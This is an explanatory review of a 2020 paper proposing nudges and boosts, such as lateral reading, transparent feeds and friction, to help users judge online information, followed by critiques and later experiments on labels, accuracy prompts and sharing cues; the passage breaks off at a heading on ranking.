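# "How behavioural sciences can promote truth, autonomy and democratic discourse online": the 2020 paper, its proposals and the tests that followed

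## What problem does the paper address, and why does it put users' autonomy first?

"How behavioural sciences can promote truth, autonomy and democratic discourse online" is a perspective article, in which researchers argue for a position and need not report new data. *Nature Human Behaviour* published it online on 15 June 2020. Its authors are Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and Ralph Hertwig of the Center for Adaptive Rationality at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky of the University of Bristol, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein of Harvard Law School. They propose ways to redesign social media, search engines and news sites so that people can judge information better and keep control of their own choices. The proposals draw on two schools of behavioural policy: "nudging", which Sunstein developed with the economist Richard Thaler, and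 "boosting", which Hertwig developed with the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff.

### Attention and unequal knowledge

The paper's diagnosis starts with the platforms' business model, which is to sell advertisers access to people's attention. Companies therefore design platforms to hold that attention. In *From clickbait to transparency*, the University of Bristol's press release for the paper, Lewandowsky suggested that this is probably why many platforms have no "dislike" button, since users stay longer when they feel that others agree with them. He thought this was harmless for holiday photos but much less so for radical opinions and falsehoods.

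Meanwhile, the supply of content keeps growing, but people have no more time to read it. In 2013 a hashtag that reached Twitter's worldwide top 50 stayed there for 17.5 hours on average; by 2016 the average was 11.9 hours. A reader who once chose a newspaper subscription now makes dozens of small decisions about individual articles, often from unfamiliar sources, and the old signs of quality (a known name, a price, decent printing) have mostly gone.

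Social media also distort people's sense of what others think. If one in a million of Facebook's two billion users believed the Earth is flat, they would still form a community of 2,000, large enough for its members to find agreement wherever they look. People then mistake the majority opinion among their own contacts for the majority opinion overall, which psychologists call a false-consensus effect.

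The paper puts most weight on how much more platforms know about users than users know about platforms. A platform may hold years of a person's location history, compare that person with millions of others, and infer things the person never disclosed, such as a taste in food from movements between restaurants. With 300 Facebook likes, a statistical model can predict someone's personality traits better than friends and family can. Users know little about what data companies collect or how companies use it to personalise what they see. Surveys in the United States and Germany found majorities against such personalisation of political content (61%), social media feeds (57%) and news (51%), though respondents objected much less to it in commerce.

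The paper puts autonomy first because people who cannot see why a post reached them cannot accept or reject the reasons. It proposes that platforms show which data and weightings lie behind a recommendation, and then let users change those weightings. This is supposed to improve people's own judgement, and therefore their beliefs, without a platform deciding for them what is true.

### Nudges, boosts and cues

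Choice architecture is the way options and information are laid out for people making a choice, such as the order of dishes on a canteen counter. A nudge changes the choice architecture to influence behaviour without removing options. Sunstein (2022), in *The rhetoric of reaction redux*, gives reminders, warnings and satellite navigation as examples and excludes taxes, subsidies and fines, because these change what a choice costs. A boost builds a skill, such as map-reading, that people can use by themselves, ideally even after the intervention has ended.

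In the paper's proposals, both kinds of intervention point users to cues of epistemic quality, meaning how far content can contribute to true beliefs, knowledge and understanding. A storm report that gives measurements and explains them has higher epistemic quality than a rumour that a storm is coming. Cues can be endogenous, meaning found in the content itself, such as a headline that promises a miracle cure, or exogenous, meaning found in its context, such as who published it, what it cites and how it spread. The best-known exogenous cue is the pattern of links used by Google's PageRank algorithm, which moved a page up the search results when many well-connected pages linked to it, regardless of its text.

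Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues build their proposals on exogenous cues, such as the number of links, references and shares, which software can count and readers can grasp without knowing the subject. Judging content is harder. In 2020, language tools could not reliably separate fact from opinion, recognise irony, or tell extremist messages from messages against extremism, since the two share keywords. That objection is now dated, but the paper's other objection still applies. Judging a claim takes background knowledge, so most readers cannot check the verdict, and whoever issues it can use it to censor.

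The boundary between the two kinds of cue is less clear than their definitions suggest. The paper lists the objectivity of an article's language as an exogenous cue, although language is part of the content. An exogenous cue is also only a proxy for accuracy, because a false article can cite more sources than a true one.

### Why not simply regulate content?

The authors see three difficulties for regulators, and each is meant to show why behavioural research has a part to play.

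Platforms can use what they know about users to weaken a rule while appearing to obey it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) was meant to ensure that people gave informed consent to the use of their personal data. Many companies got around it through choice architecture, using dialogue boxes that had "yes" already ticked or that treated inactivity as agreement. The authors conclude that regulators need behavioural research by people the industry does not pay.

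Another difficulty is that platforms and their users adapt faster than legislators can rewrite rules about particular kinds of content. People soon get around a rule that treats the symptom and ignores how users and platforms interact. Small design choices, by contrast, can change the behaviour of whole populations. The paper gives the example of WhatsApp's limit on forwarding messages, which it says "may have been" a successful response to misinformation in Brazil and India.

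A rule against bad content also raises the problem of censorship, because somebody has to decide which content is bad. The authors would leave posts where they are and give readers a better view of their context.

The authors want behavioural research to inform both law and self-regulation, and they doubt that the industry will do enough on its own, so none of this is a case against regulation. But the problem with consent boxes could also affect their own proposals. A company that can manipulate a consent form can do the same to a quality label, by placing it where few people look or by choosing the measure that makes its most profitable posts look best.

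### Does the approach protect autonomy?

Nudges have long raised concerns about autonomy. Sunstein separates educative nudges, such as labels and warnings, from architectural ones, such as automatic enrolment in a pension plan, and he grants that some nudges work through inertia and procrastination. An employee who never opens the paperwork ends up in the plan without having considered it. Critics call this manipulation, or a mandate in disguise. The philosopher Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, extends the worry to automated systems that frame one choice after another, because people may still get things done while acting on priorities that are less and less their own.

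Sunstein's usual answer is that choice architecture is inevitable, so the only question is whether it is good or bad. Koralus thinks this relies on a loose use of words. Every city has some street layout, but many old cities grew without a planner. Similarly, a choice can have a frame that nobody designed to steer anyone. This seems right about choices in general, but it is weaker for a news feed, which cannot exist until somebody writes a rule for sorting it. Koralus also argues that calling something a nudge does not make it permissible and that each nudge needs its own defence, which applies to news feeds too.

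A better defence of the 2020 proposals rests on how they are meant to work. The paper describes educative nudges as informing behaviour "as opposed to actively steering it". Ganapini (2023), in *Beyond Harm*, a draft on the ethics of content moderation, makes a similar case for "cognitive nudges", which prompt people to reason, whereas an ordinary nudge may bypass reasoning. One example is Twitter's prompt to users who are about to share an article they have not opened. Ganapini argues that such prompts support autonomy and are not paternalistic because they work through reflection. The case that boosts support autonomy is even stronger, because a person has to cooperate to learn a skill and can then use it for any purpose or not at all.

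Some of the paper's proposals fit this defence badly. The proposal to show what share of readers liked an article openly relies on the "steering power" of social norms. Another proposal is to add friction, a small effort such as one more click before sharing, which deters people who can't be bothered as well as those who stop to think. Ganapini would reply that the pause gives reasoning a chance. Perhaps it does, but whether people use the pause to reason needs testing. Informing people does not always equip them either. In a later experiment on targeted advertising, describing the targeting strategy was not enough to help users.

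#### Who chooses the cues?

Lorenz-Spreen says in the University of Bristol press release that users should ideally be able to decide without relying on independent fact checkers. But someone must still decide whether references count towards quality, and how much. The paper also suggests links to "vetted" reference sources and labels for state-controlled media, so a person or body must vet the sources and label the media.

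As safeguards, the paper proposes that interventions should be transparent and trustworthy to the public, standardisable within a category of content, and hard for bad-faith actors to game. Users could also re-weight the criteria that sort their own feeds, which gives them a say that a fact-checker's verdict does not. This narrows the problem considerably but does not remove it, because users can re-weight only the criteria a platform offers, and most people keep the default settings. Someone else would still choose those defaults, and the paper does not specify who.

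#### Does it shift the burden onto individuals?

The most far-reaching criticism came from Chater and Loewenstein (2023), two behavioural scientists who had spent much of their careers designing interventions of this type. In *The i-frame and the s-frame*, they distinguish policies that help individuals cope within existing rules (the i-frame) from policies that change the rules, norms and institutions (the s-frame). They argue that behavioural science has focused far too much on individuals.

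They argue partly that the effects are small. They cite an analysis of 126 randomised trials by two large American nudge units, covering 23 million people, which found an average effect of 1.4%, compared with 8.7% in academic journals. Selective publication explained about 70% of the gap. Their more serious objection is that individual measures crowd out structural ones. In experiments that Loewenstein ran with David Hagmann and Emily Ho, telling people about a possible green-energy nudge reduced their support for a carbon tax, but support rose when people learned how little the nudge would achieve. Companies seem to have understood this. The oil company BP promoted a personal "carbon footprint" calculator, which nearly 300,000 people completed in 2004, and so helped to turn climate change into a matter of individual conduct.

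Two of the 2020 paper's co-authors replied, in quite different tones. One of them, Hertwig, accepted much of the criticism in *The real cause of our complicity* (2023) but blamed the field's long preoccupation with human irrationality. Citing the 2020 paper, he defended boosts as one of several complementary measures. He argued that people need some protection while regulation lags, because platforms can change an algorithm overnight, and that some structural measures are politically unfeasible. He added that compulsory education, itself a structural policy, may be the most successful boost ever. Chater and Loewenstein remained unconvinced in *Where next for behavioral public policy?* (2023). They value general education because educated voters are more likely to support wise policies, but they doubt that targeted lessons change the intended behaviour.

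Sunstein rejected the premise and called the evidence for crowding out "extraordinarily weak". He argued that a survey in which people become less supportive of a carbon tax does not show that any country failed to adopt one because a nudge was available. He added that many people who favoured nudges also backed the far-reaching climate legislation that the United States passed in 2022. In *Conspiracy Theory* (2023) he went further and argued that policymakers mostly use behavioural science to reform systems.

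Sunstein is right that survey answers are limited evidence of whether crowding out affects national policy. The experiments show that the effect can occur, but they concern energy and the environment, so they leave open whether a source label on a social media post would weaken support for regulating platforms.

The 2020 proposals include both individual and structural measures. Teaching people to check a source is an individual measure, while a law requiring every platform to disclose how it sorts posts would be a structural one. The University of Bristol press release raises that possibility when it says that networks "could be obliged" to explain their weightings. The paper expresses the hope that it will inform regulation, but also that platforms will adopt these features to signal good faith and that users will avoid platforms that don't. Chater and Loewenstein's criticism applies most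 strongly to this second hope, because a company would be free to decline any change that reduces the attention it gets from users. The Berlin group has since stated the need for structural change more plainly, and the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Cognition in Online Environments* page describes both individual-level and system-level solutions as required.

#### Would it help mainly the people who need it least?

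The paper itself raises the concern that if only skilled and motivated users learn to recognise good information, the gap between them and everyone else will widen. It responds that a critical mass of such users may be enough to benefit everyone, much as a small group of early contributors built Wikipedia for all to read. If enough users reward reliable sources, producers will have a reason to meet the standard, and the supply of information will improve even for people who never look at a cue.

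The comparison with Wikipedia is only partly convincing. Wikipedia's contributors made something that others could use directly, whereas a person who checks a source and closes the page protects only themselves. Others benefit only if such users also change what they share, or if their choices affect what platforms and publishers do. The paper gives no estimate of how many users this would take.

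Nudges may do better here because they require so little effort from users. Commentators replying to Chater and Loewenstein pointed to data from dozens of firms suggesting that automatic enrolment more than tripled retirement savings among the poor. They warned that manipulative designs also harm poorer people most. The 2020 proposals therefore involve a trade-off. Boosts have the strongest claim to respect autonomy, but they require the most effort from users and so are the most likely to miss the people who would gain most. The nudges that reach nearly everyone raise the most doubt about whether they respect autonomy.

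## Which changes did it propose, and how would each work?

The authors group their proposals by where people see information online: in articles, in feeds and search results ranked by an algorithm, and in social media posts that show how other people reacted. For each setting, they name a problem, a cue that would help, a nudge that would show users the cue, and a boost that would teach users to find or apply it themselves.

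| Setting | Problem | Missing cue | Nudge | Boost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online articles | Too much information from too many scattered sources | Signs of epistemic quality, such as references | Draw attention to these signs and to outside evidence | Teach a procedure for checking them |
| Algorithmic curation (automatic selection and ordering of what a user sees) | Platforms know far more than users and can steer them unnoticed | The criteria behind recommendations and rankings | Make users aware of what shapes their feed | Help users arrange their own feed to favour good information |
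| Social media | Users see a small part of the network and mistake its opinion for everyone's | Figures for the whole network, including silent readers | Prompt users to consider these figures, and accuracy, before sharing | Teach users to judge credibility from a post's history |

In *Imagining a different online world*, a blog post about writing the paper, the authors recall that they first considered the simpler idea of using scores and labels from outside fact-checkers, as some platforms already did. They decided that this would leave the online environment itself unchanged and looked instead to Wikipedia, which displays references prominently and flags missing ones.

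### Online articles

The paper proposed that platforms help readers judge articles from unfamiliar outlets by showing what an article cites, who cites it and who owns the outlet. Platforms would also point out when an article relied on few or anonymous sources, label state-controlled media, and link important terms to vetted reference works so that readers could compare several accounts. A mock-up in the paper shows a social media post with its two sources listed, the date it first appeared, and a note that 14 accounts have promoted it elsewhere.

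Such notices should also give publishers a reason to cite their sources, although a publisher could inflate a simple count of sources by adding links that have little to do with the story. An owner's name doesn't help readers who have never heard of the owner, unless they know how to find out more.

#### Lateral reading

Lateral reading means judging a source by looking up what other sites say about it. The paper takes the idea from research at Stanford University. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched ten professional fact checkers, ten historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate live websites. In one task, participants compared two articles on bullying. One came from the American Academy of Pediatrics, a professional body with 64,000 members. The other came from the American College of Pediatricians, a group of perhaps 200 to 500 members that broke away from the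 Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples.

All ten fact checkers judged the Academy more reliable. Historians often thought both sites were reliable, and most students preferred the College. Wineburg and McGrew also scored participants' conclusions about the College from 0 to 2. The fact checkers averaged 2, the historians 0.7 and the students 0.16.

The historians and students tended to stay on a site and study features that its owner controls, such as the logo and domain name. One fact checker left the College's page after eight seconds, searched for the organisation's name and learned from Wikipedia why it had formed, returning to the article only after a minute and twenty seconds. The study was small and its fact checkers were professionals, so it shows what the skill can achieve but not how easily others can learn it.

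Teachers have often taught students to evaluate a page with checklists such as the CRAAP test, a long series of questions about the page's currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose. *Improving college students’ fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* contrasts these checklists, which encourage students to read the original page closely, with lateral reading, in which readers quickly leave it.

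#### The decision tree

To teach lateral reading, the authors propose a fast-and-frugal decision tree, which is a short chain of yes/no questions where an answer can settle the matter at any step. Emergency staff use one to sort trauma patients. If a patient can walk, treatment can wait; if not, staff go on to the next question. The paper's version would appear in a pop-up beside an article, or in a separate tool, and it has four questions:

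- Does the article link to outside references?
- Do the links lead to relevant articles from reputable sources?
- Can the reader identify the source, for instance from a clear web address or an "about" page?
- Does an independent search find other reports of the same story?

The reader judges an article unreliable at the first "no" and reliable only after four yeses. Suppose an article announces a cure for diabetes, and its two links lead to a shop that sells the cure and a general page about sugar. A reader who opens them answers "no" to the question about the links and can stop there, without needing any medical knowledge.

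The tree teaches lateral reading because a reader has to leave the article to follow its links or search for other reports. The authors hope that people who do this often enough will continue without the pop-up. They also suggest that if a fact-checker or a program rated an article unreliable, users could open the tree to see which answer led to that verdict.

The test is strict because an article needs four yeses to pass. Suppose, for illustration, that a sound article has a 90% chance of passing each question and that the chances are independent. Only about 66% of sound articles would then pass all four. If unsound articles had a 50% chance at each question, about 6% of them would pass. The tree would therefore reject most bad articles but also many good ones, including any true story that only one outlet has reported so far.

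The question about the source is also a weaker check than the one the fact checkers made. The American College of Pediatricians has an "about" page, so it would pass. The fact checker who left its site after eight seconds searched for the organisation, but readers who follow the tree search only for the story. A question such as "What do other sites say about this source?" would be closer to the skill that the tree is supposed to teach.

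### Feeds and search results

Even a reader who can judge an article well may not know why an algorithm recommended it. The more a platform relies on old data, other people's behaviour and its own inferences, the harder it is for users to understand its recommendations or notice manipulation. Recommendations can also reinforce themselves, because people click on what they see and the algorithm treats those clicks as evidence of what they like. An algorithm designed to stay current may favour recent items over important ones, and one designed to maximise clicks may favour clickbait.

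The paper proposes two nudges for how platforms display content. Platforms would clearly separate advertisements, news and friends' posts, and they would show which factors determine each post's position. The paper cites the discussion site Reddit, which already used a transparent sorting algorithm.

The paper includes a mock-up of a news feed that gives each post points for recency, total likes, the number of references it cites and friends' engagement with it, then ranks posts by their total points. Users can adjust the weight of each factor and add others. The mock-up shows four posts with their scores and an advertisement marked "sponsored".

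The paper does not work through such a change. As an illustration, suppose a user doubles the weight on friends' engagement and leaves the other weights unchanged. The last column below gives the new totals.

| Post | Recency | Likes | References | Friends' engagement | Original total | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News report with more references | 8 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 19 | 21 |
| Recent post by a friend | 6 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 17 | 26 |
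| Older post by a friend | 1 | 5 | 0 | 9 | 15 | 24 |
| News report with fewer references | 7 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 11 | 11 |

The news report with more references falls from first place to third, behind both friends' posts. If the user had doubled the weight on references instead, that report would have scored 26 and stayed in first place, ahead of the recent post from a friend, which would have scored 17.

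The example shows that giving people control does not by itself improve what they read. Someone who mostly wants news of friends can use the same settings to push well-sourced reporting down the page. The authors accept this as part of respecting users' choices. They would enable or encourage people to favour reliable sources, but not force them to.

Real feeds are also harder to explain than the mock-up, because a commercial platform may rank posts with a statistical model that uses far more than four factors. Such a platform would have to simplify either the ranking or the explanation. The mock-up does not show how a post earns its points, for example how many references are worth a seven. Whoever set that scale would influence the ranking before any user adjusted the weights.

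#### Self-nudging

The authors count adjustable feeds as a boost because they let people practise self-nudging, or arranging their own choice architecture. Reijula and Hertwig (2020), in *Self-Nudging and the Citizen Choice Architect*, argue that people can often use nudges on themselves. Someone who wants to eat fewer biscuits can put them on a high shelf. This works the same way as a canteen manager moving the desserts, but the person affected makes the decision. Online, people can turn off notifications or move a distracting app off the home screen. Adjustable feeds would also let them make poor sources harder to reach.

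Reijula and Hertwig argue that self-nudging avoids the worry about paternalism, which seems right when people choose both the goal and the means. People can put biscuits on a high shelf without anyone's help, but they can adjust a feed only if the platform reveals its sorting criteria and provides the controls. Self-nudging, the boost that best protects autonomy in feeds, therefore depends on the platform adopting the nudge first.

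### Social media

The false-consensus effect arises because people tend to connect with others like themselves and see little of the wider network. In the paper's example of a small network, one opinion leads four to two among the people a user can see but trails five to eight overall, so the user can count correctly and still wrongly conclude that most people hold it.

#### Numbers with a denominator

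Likes make the problem worse. "4,287 people liked this article" sounds like wide support, but it leaves out how many people saw the article and did nothing. Under the proposal, the message would read "4,287 of 1.5 million readers liked this article", or about 0.3%. Similarly, a post with 2,000 likes from the imagined flat-Earth community might look popular until the platform showed how small a share of its users that is.

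Showing how many people saw each post can also correct comparisons between posts. The post in the paper's mock-up has 456 likes from 125,000 viewers, or 0.36%. It has about a tenth as many likes as the article with 4,287, but a larger share of its viewers liked it.

However, the new format could also mislead readers. They might take 0.3% to mean that 99.7% disagreed, when most people scroll past without reacting to anything. To interpret the figure, they would need to know what share of readers usually like an article, which the proposed wording doesn't include. A "dislike" count or a public vote would separate disagreement from indifference, and the authors suggest a transparent crowd-sourced voting system.

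They also want platforms to report how people read articles. The University of Bristol press release gives the example of an article with 44,000 clicks that only 3,000 people, or about 7%, read to the end. If most visitors leave within seconds, the headline may have promised something the article didn't deliver. A long and demanding article could also lose readers, so this cue works best for comparing articles of a similar kind.

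#### The history of a post

A sharing cascade is the chain of people through whom a post has travelled. The authors propose a small pop-up diagram that would show the original source, which friends and public accounts passed the post on, and when. Three numbers would appear beside the diagram. Depth is the number of steps in the longest chain, maximum breadth is the largest number of people at any one step, and size is the total number of people. The cascade in the paper's drawing has a depth of 4, a maximum breadth of 5 and a size of 12.

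Two cascades of the same size can have different shapes. If one person posts a story and eleven followers share it directly, the cascade has a size of 12, a depth of 1 and a breadth of 11. If each person instead passes it to one other, the size is still 12, but the depth is 11 and the breadth is 1. According to the paper, deep and narrow cascades indicate extreme or niche topics, and broad ones indicate widely discussed issues. The dates can reveal an old story that someone keeps recirculating.

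Research on Twitter rumours gave the authors some reason to think this would help. The way a rumour spread was a better predictor of whether it was true than its wording or the people spreading it. But a pattern that a statistical model can detect across thousands of rumours may be hard to see in one diagram, and a topic can be niche without being false. The authors expect that people would need to look at a number of cascades before they could recognise informative patterns. Most users would have little reason to practise this, so it is one of the more demanding boosts.

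#### Friction before sharing

With friction, someone who tried to share a poorly sourced article would see a pop-up listing the missing cues, such as references, and would have to click once more to share it. In a blog post, the authors suggest a short delay on the share button instead. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK had tried a more demanding form, requiring readers to pass a short quiz about an article before commenting on it.

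One argument for friction is that it interrupts hasty judgement. *The case against efficiency*, a 2026 paper on friction in social media, describes how people who decide quickly rely on mental shortcuts and respond to emotional or unusual content, which also tends to spread further. A simpler nudge reminds people to think about accuracy before they share, without requiring an extra click.

The proposed pop-up would add friction only to posts that lacked certain cues, such as references, whereas WhatsApp's limit on forwarding slowed every message, true or false. The pop-up would spare well-sourced articles, but it would also flag an honest eyewitness report without references and miss a false article with many.

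#### Inoculation

Inoculation, named after vaccination, shows people a weakened form of a manipulation technique so that they recognise and resist the real thing later. It has no entry of its own in the paper's table, and the authors think it could be useful in many places online.

An inoculation usually starts with a warning that someone may try to mislead the audience, then explains how an example misleads. One version used an old cigarette advertisement that cited 20,679 physicians in support of a brand. Once people understand how the advertisement used the authority of experts to persuade, they may be quicker to question a petition against climate science signed by 31,000 people, 99% of whom have no expertise in the subject. People can also learn through the online game *Bad News*, in which they play someone who spreads disinformation and practise techniques such as impersonation, emotional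 provocation and conspiracy theories.

Unlike a fact-check, a single inoculation lesson can apply to claims that nobody has made yet. But it prepares people only for techniques the teacher knew about, so lessons need updating. The authors also extend the idea to advertising and suggest that learning whom an advertisement targets can help people detect the advertiser's strategy.

### What would count as a good intervention?

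The authors' own proposals meet their three criteria (transparency that earns public trust, standardisability and resistance to gaming) unevenly.

A feed that displays its scores does well on transparency. Standardisation is possible for news reports, which can all list their sources, but a friend's holiday post has nothing to cite. In the mock-up, both friends' posts score zero for references, though they are ranked together with the news. A platform could avoid this by ranking each type of content separately.

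Resistance to gaming is the hardest criterion to meet. Publishers can add links, and groups of fake accounts can produce likes and broad cascades. The features that software can count most easily are often the easiest to fake. Transparency can make gaming easier, because a dishonest publisher can learn from a published scoring rule exactly what to produce. The paper does not discuss how to reconcile transparency with resistance to gaming. Lateral reading is harder to game, since a publisher would have to influence what other sites say as well as what appears on its own.

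The authors also acknowledged that researchers had not tested every proposal where platforms might use it. Some of the supporting evidence came from other fields; for example, clear numerical formats help people understand medical statistics. Evidence on misinformation itself was thin and mixed. Early results favoured accuracy reminders and the inoculation game, but making publishers' names more prominent had done little to help people resist false news. That result casts some doubt on the proposal to show who stands behind an article, since a publisher's name is the simplest such cue. The authors called for more testing, but preferred to err on the side of adopting measures that empower as many people as possible because they saw so much at stake for health, safety and self-government.

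## Have the changes to platforms worked when tested?

The 2020 paper by Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues has 168 citations in Scopus, a database of academic publications, according to the University of Bristol's research portal. Hertwig cited it when he defended boosts against Chater and Loewenstein, whose objections concerned the field as a whole. Direct criticism of the paper seems rare, perhaps because it reported no results that others could dispute.

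Three of the 2020 paper's four authors later joined 27 other researchers to review the evidence. Kozyreva, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2024), in *Toolbox of individual-level interventions against online misinformation*, sorted the interventions in 81 scientific papers into nine types: accuracy prompts, debunking, friction, inoculation, lateral reading, media-literacy tips, social norms, source-credibility labels, and warning and fact-checking labels. Most of these have a counterpart in the 2020 paper, but the toolbox has no category for adjustable feeds or diagrams of sharing cascades. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Empowering Individuals* (2024), the toolbox deals with individual behaviour and leaves aside platforms' algorithms and economic incentives, so the evidence on feeds has to come from other studies.

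### Labels and ratings for news sources

Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022), in *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, tested source labels in people's own browsers. In May and June 2020 they offered a random group of participants an incentive to install NewsGuard, an extension that puts coloured shields beside links in search results and social media feeds. The shields are green for sources that NewsGuard rates as reliable and red for those it rates as unreliable. Of the 3,337 people who completed the study's two surveys, 968 also provided browsing data.

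After about three weeks, the researchers could not detect any average change in the quality of the news people read, although the study was large enough to pick up a shift of about 9% of a standard deviation. They also found no change in trust in the media or in belief in popular false stories about Covid-19 and Black Lives Matter. In the final week, 80% of the treatment group still had the extension running, so removals alone do not explain these results.

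A likelier explanation is that most participants had little to correct. In the weeks before the experiment, more than 65% of them had not visited any unreliable news sites. Among the tenth who had read the least reliable news, the average reliability score of what they read rose by 5.4% while the labels were on. It was up by 8.6% in the two weeks after 1 July, when NewsGuard stopped being free and the labels disappeared. If that result holds, these readers learned something they could use without the labels, as they would from a boost. But a tenth of 968 is fewer than 100 people, and Aslett and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance.

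A survey experiment by Celadin, Capraro and colleagues (2023), *Displaying News Source Trustworthiness Ratings Reduces Sharing Intentions for False News Posts*, gave a clearer result. The researchers showed 1,627 Americans 24 headlines, half of them false, and asked how likely they would be to share each one. For half the headlines, some participants also saw the source's trustworthiness rated from one to five stars by either eight professional fact-checkers or 970 laypeople. On a scale from 0 to 1, willingness to share the rated false headlines fell by 0.084 with the fact-checkers' ratings and by 0.042 with the laypeople's. Willingness to share true headlines did not change.

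Several differences between the two studies could explain this. The browser study measured what people read over several weeks, while the survey measured what they said they would share. Celadin and colleagues suggest that sharing is easier to change because people often share without much thought. Their stars were also more detailed than NewsGuard's shields, and the instructions explained them. The most important difference is probably how often people saw false or unreliable content. Half the headlines in the survey were false, but most people in the browser study rarely came across an unreliable site, so labels could do little to improve what they read.

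The stars also reduced willingness to share false headlines that had no rating. When fact-checkers supplied the ratings, the reduction was 0.064, about three quarters of the effect on rated headlines. Much of the benefit therefore seems to have come from reminding people that sources differ in quality.

Neither study tested the cues that the 2020 paper favoured, such as an article's references or the name of its owner. Both used other people's judgements of a source, which the authors had hoped to rely on less.

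### Accuracy prompts and content borders

If much of the effect comes from a reminder, a platform could use one without rating anybody. For instance, an accuracy prompt can ask people to judge the accuracy of one headline before they scroll through their feed. *Examining accuracy-prompt efficacy in combination with using colored borders* reports a test of such a prompt together with another of the 2020 proposals, the clear separation of different types of content. 1,524 American social media users scrolled through a simulated feed of true news, false news and ordinary social posts. One group saw the plain feed. Another first rated the accuracy of a headline, and a third did the same and then saw purple borders around all the news posts.

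The prompt alone increased sharing of true news relative to false news by 1.7 percentage points, a borderline statistically significant result. Sharing of false news was 8.8% lower than with the plain feed. The prompt had no detectable effect on likes or on sharing of social posts, which should make it easier for platforms to accept.

The borders did not make the prompt work better. People liked and shared more of the bordered news, whether it was true or false, and engaged less with social posts. A border shows that a post is news but does not show whether it is accurate. The experiment had no group that saw borders without a prompt, and it did not cover advertisements, where a clear label may matter more.

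In *Curtailing False News, Amplifying Truth*, Guriev, Henry and colleagues (2023) found much larger effects when the reminder came just before the decision to share. During the 2022 American midterm campaign, they showed 3,501 Twitter users four political tweets, two true and two false, and asked whether they wanted to share one from their own accounts. With no intervention, 28% shared a false tweet and 30% a true one. The table gives the change in percentage points under each of four interventions.

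| Step before sharing | False tweets | True tweets |
|---|---|---|
| One extra click to confirm | −3.6 | No effect |
| A warning to think carefully because much false news is circulating | −11.5 | +8.1 |
| The offer of a fact-check of the false tweets | −13.6 | −7.8 |
| A request to rate the accuracy and political slant of each tweet | −14.1 | No effect |

The warning did best overall, since people shared fewer false tweets and more true ones. The results may differ from the border experiment's partly because Guriev's participants chose among only four tweets immediately after the warning, whereas the border experiment's participants rated a single headline and then scrolled through a whole feed. A platform would also have to show its warning repeatedly, and an experiment with one decision can't measure how soon people would start to ignore it.

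Guriev and colleagues also used a statistical model of sharing to estimate why the interventions worked. Changes in people's beliefs about a tweet's accuracy played a negligible part, even when the researchers offered a fact-check. According to the model, the interventions worked mainly by making people think more about their reputation and by making sharing more inconvenient. This makes it harder to defend educative nudges as measures that merely inform. The warning taught people very little about the tweets, and seems instead to have reminded them of a motive they already had, which is arguably still compatible with autonomy.

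### Friction

The extra click in that experiment is a simple version of the friction that the 2020 paper proposed. It modestly reduced the sharing of false tweets and did not affect the sharing of true ones. Twitter's experience was less encouraging.

On 20 October 2020, shortly before the American presidential election, Twitter changed its retweet button to prompt users to add their own comment. Ershov and Morales (2024), in *Sharing News Left and Right*, examined more than 160,000 tweets by American news outlets from around that time. Retweets fell by over 15% on average. Outlets that third parties had rated as less factual lost no more than the others, and if anything lost less. Retweets of left-wing outlets fell by about 20% and those of right-wing outlets by 5%, apparently because conservative users were more likely to ignore the prompt. Ershov and Morales also found that the change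 had less effect on tweets by college football teams from mainly Republican counties than on those by other teams.

The study rates whole outlets rather than individual stories, so it could miss a change in which of an outlet's stories people shared. It is still the best evidence of what friction does on a real platform, and it suggests the same small obstacle can affect political groups very unequally.

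A simulation helps to explain why friction might reduce sharing without improving it. *Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media* (Jahn, Rendsvig and colleagues, 2023) models artificial users who either post something new or share a post from their feed. They normally prefer the most engaging posts. Friction sometimes stops them from sharing, and users who encounter it may learn to choose posts by quality from then on.

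Friction without learning reduced the number of posts but did not change their average quality. When friction had a 10% chance of blocking a share and every user learned from it, average quality rose by more than a third. More friction did not raise quality further, because it stopped users who had learned to recognise good posts from sharing them.

Jahn and colleagues experimented on a model rather than on people, and much of the result follows from the model's assumptions. Friction in the model affects good and bad posts equally often, so friction alone cannot favour the good ones. The pop-up proposed in 2020 would be more selective, and its list of missing cues might provide the learning that is needed in the model. Jahn and colleagues themselves propose short quizzes on a platform's community standards and would like to test them in a field experiment.

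Most people who have already decided to share will still do so after a prompt. In *Digital Nudges Using Emotion Regulation to Reduce Online Disinformation Sharing* (2025), 77.9% of participants who had chosen to share a piece of disinformation still shared it after a nudge of an existing type, compared with 69.8% after a nudge to take another person's perspective and 66.3% after a distraction. Because all of these participants had first chosen to share, any change of mind could only lower the percentages, and some might have reconsidered if the researchers had simply asked them again without a nudge.

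### Counts of people who did not react

Jones, Diethei and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Social Reference Cues on Misinformation Sharing on Social Media*, tested an idea close to the proposal to show likes as a share of all readers. They recruited 1,424 Twitter users for three experiments and used a browser extension to alter their feeds. In the first experiment, participants browsed for 30 minutes while the extension replaced about half of their feed with tweets from a pool of 40 false claims about Covid-19 and 10 harmless controls. When participants went to like, share or reply to a tweet, some saw Twitter's misinformation warning, some saw a message about how many people had ignored the tweet (for example, 710 of the 740 people in their network who saw it), and some saw both.

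In all three experiments, participants shared less misinformation, but no fewer control tweets, when they saw the warning together with a figure for their own network. The second experiment suggested that the combination worked by changing how much people thought others would approve of sharing such a post.

But the researchers had invented the numbers. They multiplied the tweet's real retweet count by 10 to get the size of a participant's network, and by 500 for Twitter as a whole. They then picked a random percentage between 95% and 99% for the share of people who had seen the tweet and ignored it. A tweet with 10 retweets would therefore appear to have reached 100 people in any participant's network, at least 95 of whom had ignored it.

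Jones and colleagues showed that people respond to a message that nearly everyone ignored a false post, at least when the message comes with a warning. Their experiments do not show how people would respond to true counts of how many users ignored a post. Most people also scroll past accurate posts, so showing true counts on every post might discourage people from sharing accurate posts as well as false ones. A true count could also make a false post look respectable if it was popular among a user's friends.

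### Ranking

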